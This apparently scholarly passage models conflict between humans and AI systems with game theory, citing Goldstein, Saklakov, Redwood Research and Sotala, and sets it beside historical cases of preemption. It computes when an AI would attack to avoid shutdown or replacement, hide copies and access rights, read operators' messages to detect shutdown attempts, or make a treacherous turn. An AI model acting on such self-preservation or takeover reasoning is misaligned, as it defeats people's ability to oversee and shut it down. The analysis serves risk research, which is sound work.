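The other main limitation is that the model treats the shutdown rate as a fixed input. Saklakov mentions that an AI that expected an attack would act as though the rate had risen, but leaves this out of the calculation. Including it could make a large difference, because if confronting costs 60, the AI cooperates at a shutdown rate of 1% but confronts at any rate above about 1.6%. People who became slightly more worried that such an AI would confront them could therefore give it a reason to do so.

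Because the chance of success and what the AI loses by confronting people also stay constant, the AI never gains by waiting. It confronts people at the first step or not at all. The model therefore can't represent an AI that waits while people become less able to shut it down.

### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

Goldstein (2025, *AI and Society*) applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs with roughly human abilities and argues that people and AIs would find it unusually hard to reach a settlement that both prefer to war.

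One reason the engineers and the AI might fight instead of reaching a deal is that they may disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 1, and a war would destroy 20% of them, leaving 0.8 for the winner. The engineers think they have a 90% chance of winning, so they expect 0.72 from a war. The AI thinks it has a 40% chance, so it expects 0.32. To accept a deal, they would together need at least 1.04, more than the 1 available. If the AI put its chance at 30%, they would need only 0.96 and could reach a deal.

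Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and an AI to disagree about who would win a war. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how an AI would do in a war, and weapons that work against people may have no effect on software. Either side might bluff. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and so put their own chance of winning close to 100%.

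Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, as Goldstein recognizes, since both sides might be unsure in the same way. Both might also be too pessimistic, which would make a deal easier. Goldstein's argument works only if the errors lean towards optimism. His point about human overconfidence supports this assumption for people, but he offers less reason to think AIs would overrate their chances.

The other obstacle is a shift in power. Suppose people and an AI have resources worth 1 to divide this year and again next year. A war in either year would destroy a fifth of whatever was still to be divided, and the winner would take the rest. If people have a 90% chance of winning now, they can expect 1.44 from fighting. If their chance will fall to 10% next year, the AI will then be able to demand 0.72, leaving them with 0.28. Even if they kept everything this year, peace would give them only 1.28, so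 they do better to fight now. The AI would promise them more, because it can expect only 0.16 from a war this year, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

A smaller shift needn't lead to war. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50%, they could keep up to 0.6 next year, and peace could be worth as much as 1.6 to them. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational opponents may be able to bargain through gradual changes in power. But AI may not change gradually, because more computing power can bring sudden new abilities and AIs may begin to improve themselves. Rapid change also leaves the weakening side less time to find allies or reach an agreement.

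Some deals would shift the balance of power. In a human conflict, ceding the Golan Heights would do this, because whoever holds the high ground has a military advantage. Goldstein argues that an off-switch creates the same problem. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of winning a war, so it will fight unless it gets at least 32% of the resources. People offer it half if it accepts an off-switch. The switch would cut its chance of winning to 5%, and people could then reduce its share to 4% without giving it a reason to fight. An AI that foresees this will refuse the offer, even though it would much rather have half the resources than fight.

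Most AIs already run under human control, so a real negotiation would probably be about limiting or removing an off switch that people already had. People would then face the same problem, because each restriction they accepted would leave them less able to resist the next demand. Goldstein adds that an AI's right to improve itself raises a similar problem, because even a limited right would make the AI somewhat stronger.

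A reader who commented on Goldstein's online summary objected that this assumes an AI that people can negotiate with, and had always pictured AI catastrophe as more like a hurricane or an asteroid. If the reader is right, bargaining and deterrence are useless. People would still have a reason to act early, because they can lose control of a system that never thinks about them, but the AI would not act out of fear of people.

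### When fear matters

In Salib and Goldstein's matrix, both sides would attack even if each had a perfect guarantee that the other would leave it alone, so fear isn't what makes them attack. A player gains 2,000 by attacking an opponent who is certain to hold back and 1,000 by attacking one who is certain to attack, so the incentive is strongest when there is nothing to fear.

In a prisoner's dilemma, one side's vulnerability can give the other an opportunity to attack. An AI might attack because the off-switch had stopped working and it could take the company's computers with little risk. Salib and Goldstein think that whoever moves first has a strong advantage, so the AI might also hurry, though they add that a delay can be worthwhile if it allows better planning. But fear that people were about to act wouldn't be its reason for wanting a war.

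Use-it-or-lose-it instability requires an assurance game, where fear of the other side is the only reason to attack. Good evidence that the other side means no harm can therefore be enough to prevent a war. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by attacking even if the other is peaceful, so such evidence only identifies an easier target. Peace then depends on reducing the gains from attacking or making peace more valuable.

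The two sides may rank the possible outcomes differently. The company might want to replace the AI no matter what the AI does, while the AI would be content to keep working. The AI would then have a real use-it-or-lose-it motive, but its fear of being replaced would be justified. Reassuring the AI wouldn't help, because the company would be lying.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses relations between humans and AI as an assurance game, but warns that a game in which each side moves only once is too simple. It also argues that AI development currently doesn't meet three conditions for cooperation. Even developers can't see what an AI is trying to achieve, AIs have no reason to believe people are looking after their welfare, and AIs have no way to deal with people who break an agreement.

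Goldstein's article on war includes an assurance game about how destructive a war becomes once it has started. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore escalate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Salib and Goldstein's matrix doesn't include this choice, because every attack in it is total.

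Salib and Goldstein's proposed way out of the prisoner's dilemma, trade between people and AIs, also leads to an assurance game. Both sides earn 3 from each round of trade, so after 1,667 rounds trade is worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. They argue that cooperation is then the rational choice, partly because it is also the safer bet. But making it the safer bet takes more trade than they suggest. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade can expect 3,000 from attacking, so trading is the safer bet only if it is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 rounds. If trade is worth 5,001, a 0.2% chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. In the appendix's example, which uses smaller numbers, both choices have an expected payoff of 6 at the same even odds, although Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as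 the safer one.

### Peace and mutual attack in the same model

Saklakov calls the game between people and the AI an assurance game, but the theorem shows only that peace is possible when the AI would lose by confronting people who trust it. Mutual attack may also be an equilibrium in that case, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. This requires that people do better by preempting an AI that fights than by trusting it, as Saklakov's payoffs assume, and that the AI get at least as much by fighting people who preempt it as the 0 it gets by submitting.

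Whether the AI's condition holds depends on the cost of confrontation. If the AI always wins, as the model assumes, fighting back is worth 99 − C, which is positive at any cost below 99. At g = 0.99 and p = 0.01, there are then three ranges:

| Cost of confronting | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 48.75 | No stable peace |
| Between 48.75 and 99 | Peace and mutual attack are both possible |
| Above 99 | Peace only |

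Use-it-or-lose-it instability occurs in the middle range of costs. That range is narrower if the AI might fail against people who are already moving to shut it down. With a 75% chance of success, and nothing to gain if it fails, the AI would fight back only at costs below about 74. If its chance of success were below about 49%, the range would disappear, because the AI would do better to submit at any cost high enough to allow peace.

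Suppose the AI is certain to win a confrontation, but confronting people lowers its payoff by 60. If people leave it alone for now, cooperating is worth 50.25 to it and confronting is worth 39, so it prefers to cooperate. But if people are about to shut it down, cooperating is worth nothing, while confronting is still worth 39. The AI should therefore confront them if it thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that they are about to shut it down.

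People may need much less evidence than that. Suppose peace is worth 100 to them, a needless shutdown 80, a fight that they begin in time 0, and a takeover −1,000. By Schelling's condition, they should shut the AI down if they see more than about a 2% chance that it is about to attack. The threshold is low because a needless shutdown is only slightly worse for them than peace, while a takeover is disastrous. If they think the chance is 5%, they will shut the AI down. An AI that can work this out will put the chance of a shutdown far above the 22% it needs to attack first, even though both sides would have preferred peace.

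Saklakov's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each side knows the other's payoffs. People who knew that the AI would lose by attacking could safely trust it, as long as they were also sure that it trusted them. But Saklakov argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives could be computationally intractable, because it would mean solving the same enormous planning problem the AI faces. If so, people may be unable to bring their estimate below 2%, even for an AI that has no wish to fight.

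## How a loss of shutdown capacity changes each side's timing

In Goldstein's bargaining example, people's chance of winning a war falls over time, but they know what kind of opponent they face. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the AI's risks and its chance of success stay the same, so it never gains by waiting. The engineers in the opening example don't know whether the AI is hostile, and they also expect their chance of shutting it down to fall from 90% to 50% within a year.

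Two conditions, one for people and one for the AI, show how a loss of shutdown capacity affects the timing of a conflict. Both are illustrations made for this report, not results from the literature. Their numbers are arbitrary, so they show the direction and rough relative size of each effect but can't predict when a real company or AI would act.

### When people should act before they are sure

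Let h be the chance that the AI is hostile, L the loss if people fail to stop a hostile AI, and c the loss from a shutdown. Let $s_1$ be shutdown capacity now and $s_2$ shutdown capacity after a delay. Suppose the delay would reveal whether the AI is hostile and the AI would do no harm before then.

If people act now, they pay c whatever the AI is like, and they also lose L if it is hostile and the attempt fails. Their expected cost is c + h(1 − $s_1$)L. If they wait, they pay nothing when the AI turns out to be harmless. When it turns out to be hostile, they pay c and fail with chance 1 − $s_2$, so the expected cost of waiting is h(c + (1 − $s_2$)L). Acting now is better when

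$$\frac{h}{1-h} > \frac{c}{(s_1-s_2)L}$$

The left side is the odds that the AI is hostile. The right side compares the cost of a shutdown with the extra protection people get by acting early. The table uses a loss of 100 and a shutdown cost of 5.

| Shutdown capacity now | Shutdown capacity later | Act now if the chance of hostility is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 20% |
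| 0.90 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Never a reason to hurry |

The third row shows the engineers' forecast. If they think there is a 15% chance that the AI is hostile, they should shut it down now, even though it is probably harmless. If they instead expect their capacity to fall only to 0.85, they should keep investigating.

People hurry when they expect their ability to shut the AI down to decline. If an off-switch works only 40% of the time but will work just as well next year, they lose nothing by first finding out whether they need it. A company with a strong but deteriorating switch has more reason to act today than one with a weak, stable switch.

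These thresholds assume that people who wait will learn whether the AI is hostile. Suppose instead that their tests would catch only half of hostile AIs but would never flag a harmless one. If shutdown capacity falls from 0.90 to 0.85, an immediate shutdown is then justified above a 10% chance of hostility instead of 50%. If it falls to 0.40, the threshold is about 7%. Poor tests can therefore give people almost as strong a reason to act early as a large loss of shutdown capacity does, as long as capacity is falling at least a little.

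*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws on economists' finding that a firm facing an irreversible and uncertain investment often does better to delay until it knows more. A firm has less reason to wait if it fears that a rival will move first, and humans similarly have less reason to wait if they expect to lose the off-switch.

A shutdown may be easier to reverse than an investment, since people might be able to restart a system they have paused. If that reduces the harm done by a shutdown from 5 to 1, a fall in shutdown capacity from 0.90 to 0.40 would justify pausing the AI on very weak evidence, a 2% chance that it is hostile. The AI would see this as less of a threat if it believed people would restart it.

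### What chance of success an AI would need

In Saklakov's model a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with chance q, that failure leaves the AI with nothing, and that an attack has no other cost. As before, p is the shutdown rate and g is the weight the AI gives to a reward one step later. An attack uses up the current step and, if it works, secures the reward from every later one. It is better than cooperating when

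$$q > \frac{1-g}{g\,(1-g(1-p))}$$

| Shutdown rate per step | Chance of success needed at g = 0.99 | Chance of success needed at g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | Never attacks |
| 1% | 51% | Never attacks |
| 5% | 17% | 77% |
| 10% | 9% | 58% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 100% | 1% | 11% |

A far-sighted AI that expects people to leave it running won't attack unless it is almost sure to win. If it expects a shutdown at the next step, it has so little to lose that it will attack with a 1% chance of winning. It becomes more willing to attack even though its strength and goals haven't changed.

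The column for g = 0.9 roughly represents an AI with modest goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, from closed-ended goals, which are limited in time and space, such as having fun tonight. An AI that only wants to finish a short job has little use for freedom next year, much like an AI that gives little weight to the future. At g = 0.9 and a 1% shutdown rate, the AI wouldn't attack even if it were certain to win, because it would give up one step's reward for safety that it hardly values. Saklakov's threshold is consistent with this. At that shutdown rate, and with no added penalty for confrontation, an AI gains by confronting people only if g is above about 0.91.

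Modest goals make an AI less dangerous, but they also make fear of shutdown a more important reason for it to attack. Suppose a far-sighted AI and an AI with modest goals each have a 60% chance of a successful takeover. Only the far-sighted AI attacks when the shutdown rate is 1%, but both attack when it is 10%. By becoming more likely to shut the AIs down, people provoke the modest one to attack, while the far-sighted one would have attacked anyway.

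Some goals take few resources but a lot of time. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers AIs for which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. In one example, such an AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, thinks there is a 51% chance that people would pay it as promised, and would cooperate for about $394. An AI that valued every additional resource equally would want more than half the universe to cooperate.

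But this AI is content only while it thinks people are at least slightly more likely to pay it than its rebellion is to succeed. If it thought there was only a 49% chance that people would pay, no sum would be large enough, because even unlimited wealth is worth only a little more to it than a few hundred dollars. A rumour that the company planned to delete it could easily reduce its trust by that much, so an AI that would be satisfied with a few hundred dollars can still attack when it expects a shutdown.

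### How each side's fear can confirm the other's

People decide whether to shut the AI down based partly on the chance that it will turn against them. The AI decides whether to turn against them based partly on the chance that they will shut it down, so each side's decision affects the other's.

Suppose people think there is a 4% chance that the AI will turn on them whatever they do, and a 20% chance that it will do so only if it expects a shutdown. Otherwise it is harmless. Shutdown capacity will fall from 0.90 to 0.40, so people should act now if the total chance of hostility is above 9%. An AI that turns on people only if it expects a shutdown has g = 0.99 and a 30% chance of taking over.

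If everyone is calm, people replace AIs only routinely, at a rate of 1% per step. The fearful AI would need a 51% chance of success, so it keeps working. People therefore have to worry only about the 4%, which is below their threshold, so they have no reason to hurry.

If everyone is alarmed, the fearful AI expects a shutdown at the next step, so about a 1% chance of success is enough to justify an attack. It will attack even if its chance has dropped to 10% because people are already acting against it. People now face a 24% chance of hostility, well above their threshold for a shutdown, so they should shut the AI down at once, as it expected.

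The two cases involve the same technology and goals and differ only in the two sides' expectations, which produce the behaviour that confirms them. A fairly small event, such as the discovery of an unexplained copy of the AI in a foreign data centre or a leaked message about replacing it, could move both sides from calm to alarm.

Whether the alarm can last depends on how far people expect shutdown capacity to fall. If they expected it to fall only to 0.85, their threshold would be 50%. They would have no reason to hurry even if they expected every fearful AI to attack, and an AI that understood this could stop expecting an immediate shutdown. With these numbers, alarm can sustain itself only if people expect to lose more than about 16 percentage points of shutdown capacity. Erosion can therefore make an ordinary scare much harder to end, even if something else caused it.

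Promises are a weak remedy for this instability. Potapov points out that people may be unable to commit to keep cooperating if they later come to see the AI as more threatening, and that the AI may be unable to show that it won't exploit an opportunity to take over. Potapov also argues that good reasons to expect early cooperation from an AI would make people less inclined to preempt it, and so help the cooperation last. That would work in this example, because people who expected calm would be right to wait. It would fail if people put the chance of unprovoked hostility at 12% instead of 4%, since they should then act even if they could completely reassure the fearful AI.

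### Why erosion alone makes an AI wait

As people lose the capacity to shut an AI down, they face more pressure to act, while the AI can be more patient. Suppose there is a 2% chance at each step that people try to shut the AI down, and that a failed attempt changes nothing. If their capacity is 0.90, the shutdown rate is 1.8% per step, and a far-sighted AI would attack only if its chance of success were at least about 36%. If their capacity is 0.40, the rate falls to 0.8% and the threshold rises to about 56%.

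When an AI threatens people's ability to shut it down, people lose their means of retaliation by waiting, while the AI becomes safer. This differs from a standoff between two nuclear powers with exposed bombers, where both sides can lose their forces by waiting. The AI has a reason to move early only if it expects people to do so, or if something else is about to end its chance to act.

An AI whose chances of winning are improving also has a reason to wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the resulting behaviour a treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once it is too strong for anyone to stop. If AIs behave this way, mutual fear might never lead to an early war, and people would see good behaviour until they had already lost.

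This objection holds only if waiting is not too risky for the AI. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that waiting might be better if the AI became more capable over time. Suppose a far-sighted AI has a 60% chance of success now and could improve its chances by waiting 50 steps. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, it should wait if its chance of success would rise above about 76%. At 2% per step, it should attack now even if it would be certain to win after 50 steps, partly because there is a 64% chance that people would shut it down first.

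An AI that waits therefore relies on people waiting too, but its waiting gives them less reason to. If a hostile AI would behave perfectly until it could win, people learn nothing about whether an AI is hostile by watching it. In that case, if their shutdown capacity is 0.90 and will fall by any amount, they should act now whenever the chance of hostility is above about 6%. Good behaviour would reassure them only if they thought that a hostile AI might have revealed itself by now. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a related worry that training AIs to avoid risks might remove the warning that a failed early rebellion would provide and leave only the rebellions that people can't stop.

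#### When a successor is about to replace the AI

An AI may have limited time to act even if people don't fear it. Companies replace their systems when better ones become available, and Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. Reassuring the AI that the company doesn't suspect it wouldn't remove this time pressure, because the company would replace it anyway.

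The timing is different if the AI knows when it will be replaced. If nothing else threatens a far-sighted AI and its chance of success stays the same, it should keep working and collecting its reward until the last step before its replacement. At that point, it needs only slightly more than a 1% chance of success to make acting worthwhile. If the date is uncertain, waiting becomes risky and the AI may act earlier. The weeks before a planned replacement could therefore be more dangerous than the months before them, even if the AI has behaved well throughout.

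Replacement is much less threatening to an AI if its successor will pursue the same goals. Redwood Research describes three ways this could happen: successive AIs might develop similar goals by default, a later AI might reward an earlier one for its help, or the earlier AI might influence its successor's training. It doubts that any of these is generally reliable. An AI that cares about its own survival gets nothing from a successor that merely resembles it. An AI secretly trying to align its successor would also be attempting something its developers had failed to do with it, even though they could work openly.

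Redwood Research mentions that developers could change the training data between generations to make successive misaligned AIs less likely to share goals. This might prevent a conspiracy across generations, but it could also give an AI a stronger incentive to act alone, because it could no longer expect its successor to carry on its work.

Many early AIs may still not attempt a takeover. In Redwood Research's fictional example, a misaligned AI finds several security holes in its data centre but decides that none is worth the risk of getting caught. It sabotages some safety research but never attempts a takeover, and is replaced by a stronger AI that takes over successfully. The condition above assumes that an AI that fails loses only what it would otherwise have earned. An AI that still hopes to influence its successors could lose that influence too if people caught it, so it would need better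 odds.

### What happens if the AI hides the erosion

People who don't know that they are losing the ability to shut down an AI have no reason to hurry, and if the AI knows they are unaware, it has no reason to expect an early shutdown. The AI might therefore prevent a crisis by hiding its extra copies and access rights.

Hiding extra copies works only until someone finds them. Suppose the engineers start with a 5% estimate that the AI is hostile. They think a hostile AI would have hidden copies 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, perhaps through a fault in the records. If they find hidden copies, they should raise their estimate to about 30%. They also learn that their shutdown capacity is falling. If it is now 0.70 and heading for 0.40, they should shut the AI down at any estimate above 14%, so the discovery gives them a strong reason to act immediately when they had seen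 no urgency before.

Hidden copies are weaker evidence the more reason harmless AIs have to hide them too. An AI that made copies only to protect against hardware failure might keep quiet because it expected the engineers to panic. If harmless AIs hid their copies 40% of the time, the same discovery would raise the estimate only to about 10%, and the engineers should keep investigating.

Concealment can also last long enough to prevent a crisis. If the engineers find the copies only when their capacity has fallen to 0.40 and is heading for 0.35, their threshold is back at 50%. They may still decide to try a shutdown, but they have little to lose by investigating first. They had the most reason to act quickly earlier in the fall, when they didn't know it was happening. They have avoided a hasty shutdown, but they have also lost most of their ability to shut the AI down if necessary.

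Suspicion alone can create some of the same pressure. Engineers who know that an AI could hide copies of itself can't infer from unchanged records that their capacity to shut it down is steady. They may reasonably assume that this capacity will fall, and a harmless AI that has made no copies may be unable to prove them wrong.

### Whether an AI would prefer slow independence

Potapov proposes that an advanced AI could become safe from shutdown without fighting people, by cooperating with them while it builds an industrial base away from Earth. Mars, for example, has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many useful minerals. The base would need precision parts and replacement equipment from Earth for a long time, but it could gradually begin to produce them itself. Potapov expects the project to take decades or perhaps a century, even with much better robots.

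An AI that expected its risk of shutdown to decline would find an early attack less attractive, because cooperation would become more valuable. A war would also cut off supplies that the AI needed while its base was still fragile. Suppose the shutdown rate is 1% per step for 50 steps and then zero. A far-sighted AI would need about a 69% chance of success to attack at the start, compared with 51% if the rate stayed at 1%. Potapov makes this argument only qualitatively, but the calculation supports it.

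The AI's peaceful plan would also end people's ability to stop it. If their shutdown capacity fell from 0.90 to 0.45 within a year, people would have a reason to act if the chance of hostility were above 10%. The same would be true if the fall came from an AI seizing control of its servers. Potapov also notes that distant robotic work tends to need looser supervision, so people might lose some control before the base could survive without them. For a while, they could also retaliate by withholding parts.

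A slow transition gives people much less reason to hurry. If their capacity fell by one percentage point a year for fifty years, acting this year instead of next would be justified only if the chance that the AI was hostile were above 83%, provided that another year would reveal whether it was. Goldstein's argument that rivals may be able to bargain through gradual changes in power also supports this conclusion.

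But people could make the same decision every year until their capacity was gone. If they learned only a little each year, they might not see enough evidence in time. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, describes a similar gradual takeover on Earth. Companies and governments hand more and more functions to AIs. They know this is risky but continue because the AIs are profitable and too much depends on them. This takeover involves no crisis or first strike. Use-it-or-lose-it instability is therefore less likely when an AI becomes independent slowly, but people are still not safe.

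Potapov thinks many reasons for conflict would disappear once the AI no longer needed Earth. Fear of shutdown would be one of them, and the condition above implies that an AI with no risk of shutdown never attacks. However, the condition treats freedom from shutdown as the only thing the AI could gain by attacking. An independent AI might still want Earth's factories or raw materials, and people would have lost their main way to punish it for taking them. Potapov accepts that good relations would then depend on the AI's values and on what each side could gain from cooperation.

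### When there are many groups of people and many AIs

Saklakov notes that some groups might want to shut down an AI while others want to keep it running for economic or strategic advantage. Suppose ten groups can each order a shutdown, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of doing so at any step. The AI then faces about a 2% chance of shutdown per step. If only one such group existed, a far-sighted AI would attack only if its chance of success were at least about 84%. With all ten, that threshold falls to about 34%. A company's promise not to shut the AI down wouldn't remove the risk that a regulator or a foreign government would.

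Requiring all ten groups to agree would make a shutdown much less likely and reassure the AI. But it might also leave humans unable to carry out a necessary shutdown, because a hostile AI would need to persuade only one group to refuse.

Competition makes some companies slower to shut down a suspicious AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a disaster would harm every competitor equally. The size of the disaster then has no effect on whether a company deploys its AI or waits, because the company would suffer the same harm if its rival caused the disaster. A company deciding whether to shut down a suspicious AI may reason similarly. Suppose a shutdown costs it 20 instead of 5 because it would fall behind, and prevents only half of the expected loss because a rival's AI might cause the same disaster. If shutdown capacity is about to fall from 0.90 to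 0.40, the company should shut the AI down only if the chance that it is hostile is above 44%, while humanity as a whole should do so above 9%.

The race would make this company's AI less afraid of an early shutdown. It would also let shutdown capacity keep falling, which would benefit an AI waiting for a better opportunity.

Competition among AIs has the opposite effect and gives an AI reason to attack sooner. Sotala argues that an AI might attack despite slim chances if it expected another AI to move first and leave it with even worse ones. In Sotala's scenario of "the wars of the desperate AIs", several weak systems attack for this reason and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Suppose a far-sighted AI faces a 1% shutdown rate and a 5% chance at each step that a rival will seize control and shut it out. If a successful takeover would end both risks, the AI should attack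 when its chance of success is above about 15%. Without the rival, the threshold would be 51%. People can't remove this motive by promising to leave the AI alone, because the added threat comes from the rival.

Sotala adds that such an AI might want only enough independence to defend itself against stronger AIs, rather than world domination. Its first steps could look the same to the engineers in either case, and they might shut it down for preparing an attack that it never intended to make.

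AIs don't need a common government to threaten people. Goldstein suggests that loosely coordinated AIs could fight something like a guerrilla war. Saklakov conjectures that one AI with a reason to seize power could destabilize people's relations with all the others. This could happen if people couldn't tell which AI was dangerous and so shut down all similar systems. Peaceful AIs would then have good reason to expect to be shut down too.

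One AI may consist of many running copies. Forethought distinguishes a copy from the underlying model and notes that a copy may or may not care what happens to the others. A copy that cares about all of them loses little when a company shuts one down. A copy that cares only about itself could be shut down whenever its task ends, so its shutdown rate would be very high, though it would usually have only a small chance of taking over alone.

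### When the AI reacts faster than people

Goldstein warns that AIs may force people to make hurried decisions. A fast AI can also keep people under constant use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because its speed reduces their chance of shutting it down after a warning. Suppose an off-switch has a 90% chance of working if people use it before the AI attacks. If the AI needs only minutes to disable it and the responsible managers need an hour to meet, that chance might be 40% once they see the first sign of an attack. They would then have a reason to use it at a 9% chance of hostility, even if the switch hadn't deteriorated.

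The AI's speed may make it more willing to wait, because it could detect a shutdown attempt and attack before the attempt succeeded. Take a far-sighted AI with a 30% chance of a successful takeover and a 10% shutdown rate. If shutdowns came without warning, it would do best to attack immediately. If it could detect four out of five attempts in advance, for example by reading its operators' messages, and attack then with the same 30% chance, it would do slightly better to keep working.

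An AI that waits to attack until it detects a shutdown attempt needs accurate warning, because it might mistake a routine drill or an angry message for an attempt. Since detection could trigger an attack, the engineers would have a reason to plan any real shutdown in secret. That secrecy would make the AI's warning signs less reliable and give it more reason to attack before a shutdown attempt came.

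## How people have acted when their forces were vulnerable

Fear of an imminent attack has rarely been the main cause of a war between states, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), he counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected the other side to attack very soon. Among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967.

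Even these cases are open to dispute, because Gavin's objection to blaming the First World War on military pressures applies to them too. China feared that American troops advancing through North Korea would go on to attack it, but it also wanted to save a communist neighbour.

Preventive wars are more common than preemptive ones. Together they make up between a fifth and a third of the major wars since Napoleon, depending on how one classifies doubtful cases. This matters for the engineers in the opening example because their motive is preventive at first.

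Reiter's count shows that few wars are preemptive, but not how often governments attack when they have vulnerable forces and think an enemy is about to strike. If there had been six such crises since 1816, three preemptive wars would mean that half ended in a first strike, but if there had been 300, it would be 1%. Nobody has a complete list of these crises, partly because the ones that ended quietly left less of a record.

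### The war of June 1967

In mid-May 1967, the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. President Nasser moved Egyptian divisions into the Sinai, told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves but couldn't keep them in uniform for long. They made up much of its workforce, so waiting hurt its economy even if Egypt did nothing more.

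In May 1967, the Egyptian and Israeli air forces were both exposed. Egypt's planes stood in the open, and Israel was so small that enemy aircraft could reach its few airfields within minutes. Israeli generals argued that each day of delay would cost lives. The Israeli cabinet split evenly in late May over whether to attack, and decided to wait while it sought American help. Then Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt, which threatened Israel with a second front. On 4 June the cabinet voted for war. The next morning Israel sent almost its whole air force to Egypt, leaving about a dozen fighters to defend the country. Within hours it had destroyed most of Egypt's planes.

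Schelling's condition for striking first fits much of Israel's decision to attack in 1967. The blockade and the cost of mobilization reduced the value of continued peace for Israel. The planes on Egypt's airfields made a first strike attractive, and Israel's own exposure made it dangerous to be struck first. It is uncertain how likely Egypt was to attack. President Johnson told Israel's foreign minister that American intelligence didn't expect an Egyptian attack, and that Israel would win easily if one came. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. Israel may therefore have acted out of fear, on a fairly low estimate of the danger, or it may have preferred a successful surprise attack to the peace on offer, in which case fear didn't cause the war.

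Egypt's air force was also vulnerable in 1967, but Nasser let Israel strike first. He expected an attack, and his air force commander warned that a first blow could cripple the force, but he was afraid that the United States would join a war that Egypt had started. In October 1973, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, the Israeli chief of staff asked permission to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because Israel would need American support and might lose it by firing the first shot. By then Egypt had also built concrete shelters for its aircraft, so a surprise attack would have achieved less than in 1967.

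### Nuclear rivals that held back

No country has launched a preemptive nuclear strike, although at times one side could have destroyed much of the other's force. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to fire. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, helped plan a small surprise attack on Soviet missiles and bomber bases. The planners thought it had a fair chance of success, but surviving Soviet weapons might still have killed millions of Americans. President Kennedy did not order the attack.

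Forces may have remained vulnerable even after both superpowers had missile submarines. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States was much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars had believed. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors have since made it harder to protect weapons by hiding them or burying them in concrete. If they are right, governments have spent long periods in roughly the condition Wohlstetter feared, without a nuclear war. Some of those governments may not have known how exposed they were, and a government that thinks its submarines are safe has no reason to launch their missiles early for fear of losing them.

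When governments did know their weapons were vulnerable, they usually tried to protect them. They put missiles in underground silos and at sea, and kept bombers ready to take off. Wilson describes how Wohlstetter's group at RAND recommended in 1956 that American bombers take off within minutes of a warning. Under a procedure called "fail-safe", they would fly to an agreed point and continue to their targets only if they received a special order. The air force could then save its bombers without first deciding whether the warning was real.

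But the Soviet Union couldn't see that order. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, shared Gromyko's worry that the flights could provoke a mistaken attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried that one of the pilots might have a "mental blackout", mistake some slight signal for the order to attack, and start a war by chance.

Governments also raised their alert levels during crises. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States moved to the second-highest of its five alert levels. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) describes this as the only time it has done so. A higher alert makes forces harder to destroy on the ground, but it also lets them attack sooner, and the enemy can't tell which of the two its rival intends.

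Another response was to let people other than the top leaders order a launch. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker if the leadership was dead or out of reach. With such arrangements, an enemy gains less by killing the leaders or cutting their telephone lines, so the leaders have less reason to fire early. But more people, or more machines, can then start a war by mistake.

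False alarms test all of these arrangements. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2019) recounts that he later called his decision "a guess". Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. His reasoning fits the theory, because five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. But the system relied on one officer's judgment, and nobody knows how his superiors would have responded to a warning of 500 missiles.

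### Why nobody has fired first

The theory may be wrong about what causes wars. Gavin takes roughly this view. Besides Pearl Harbor and 1914, he cites Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, signs of which had been visible for months, and the naval arms race between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century, which was the most intense of its time but did not lead to war. On this view, governments attack because of what they want, and the state of their weapons mainly affects when and how they attack.

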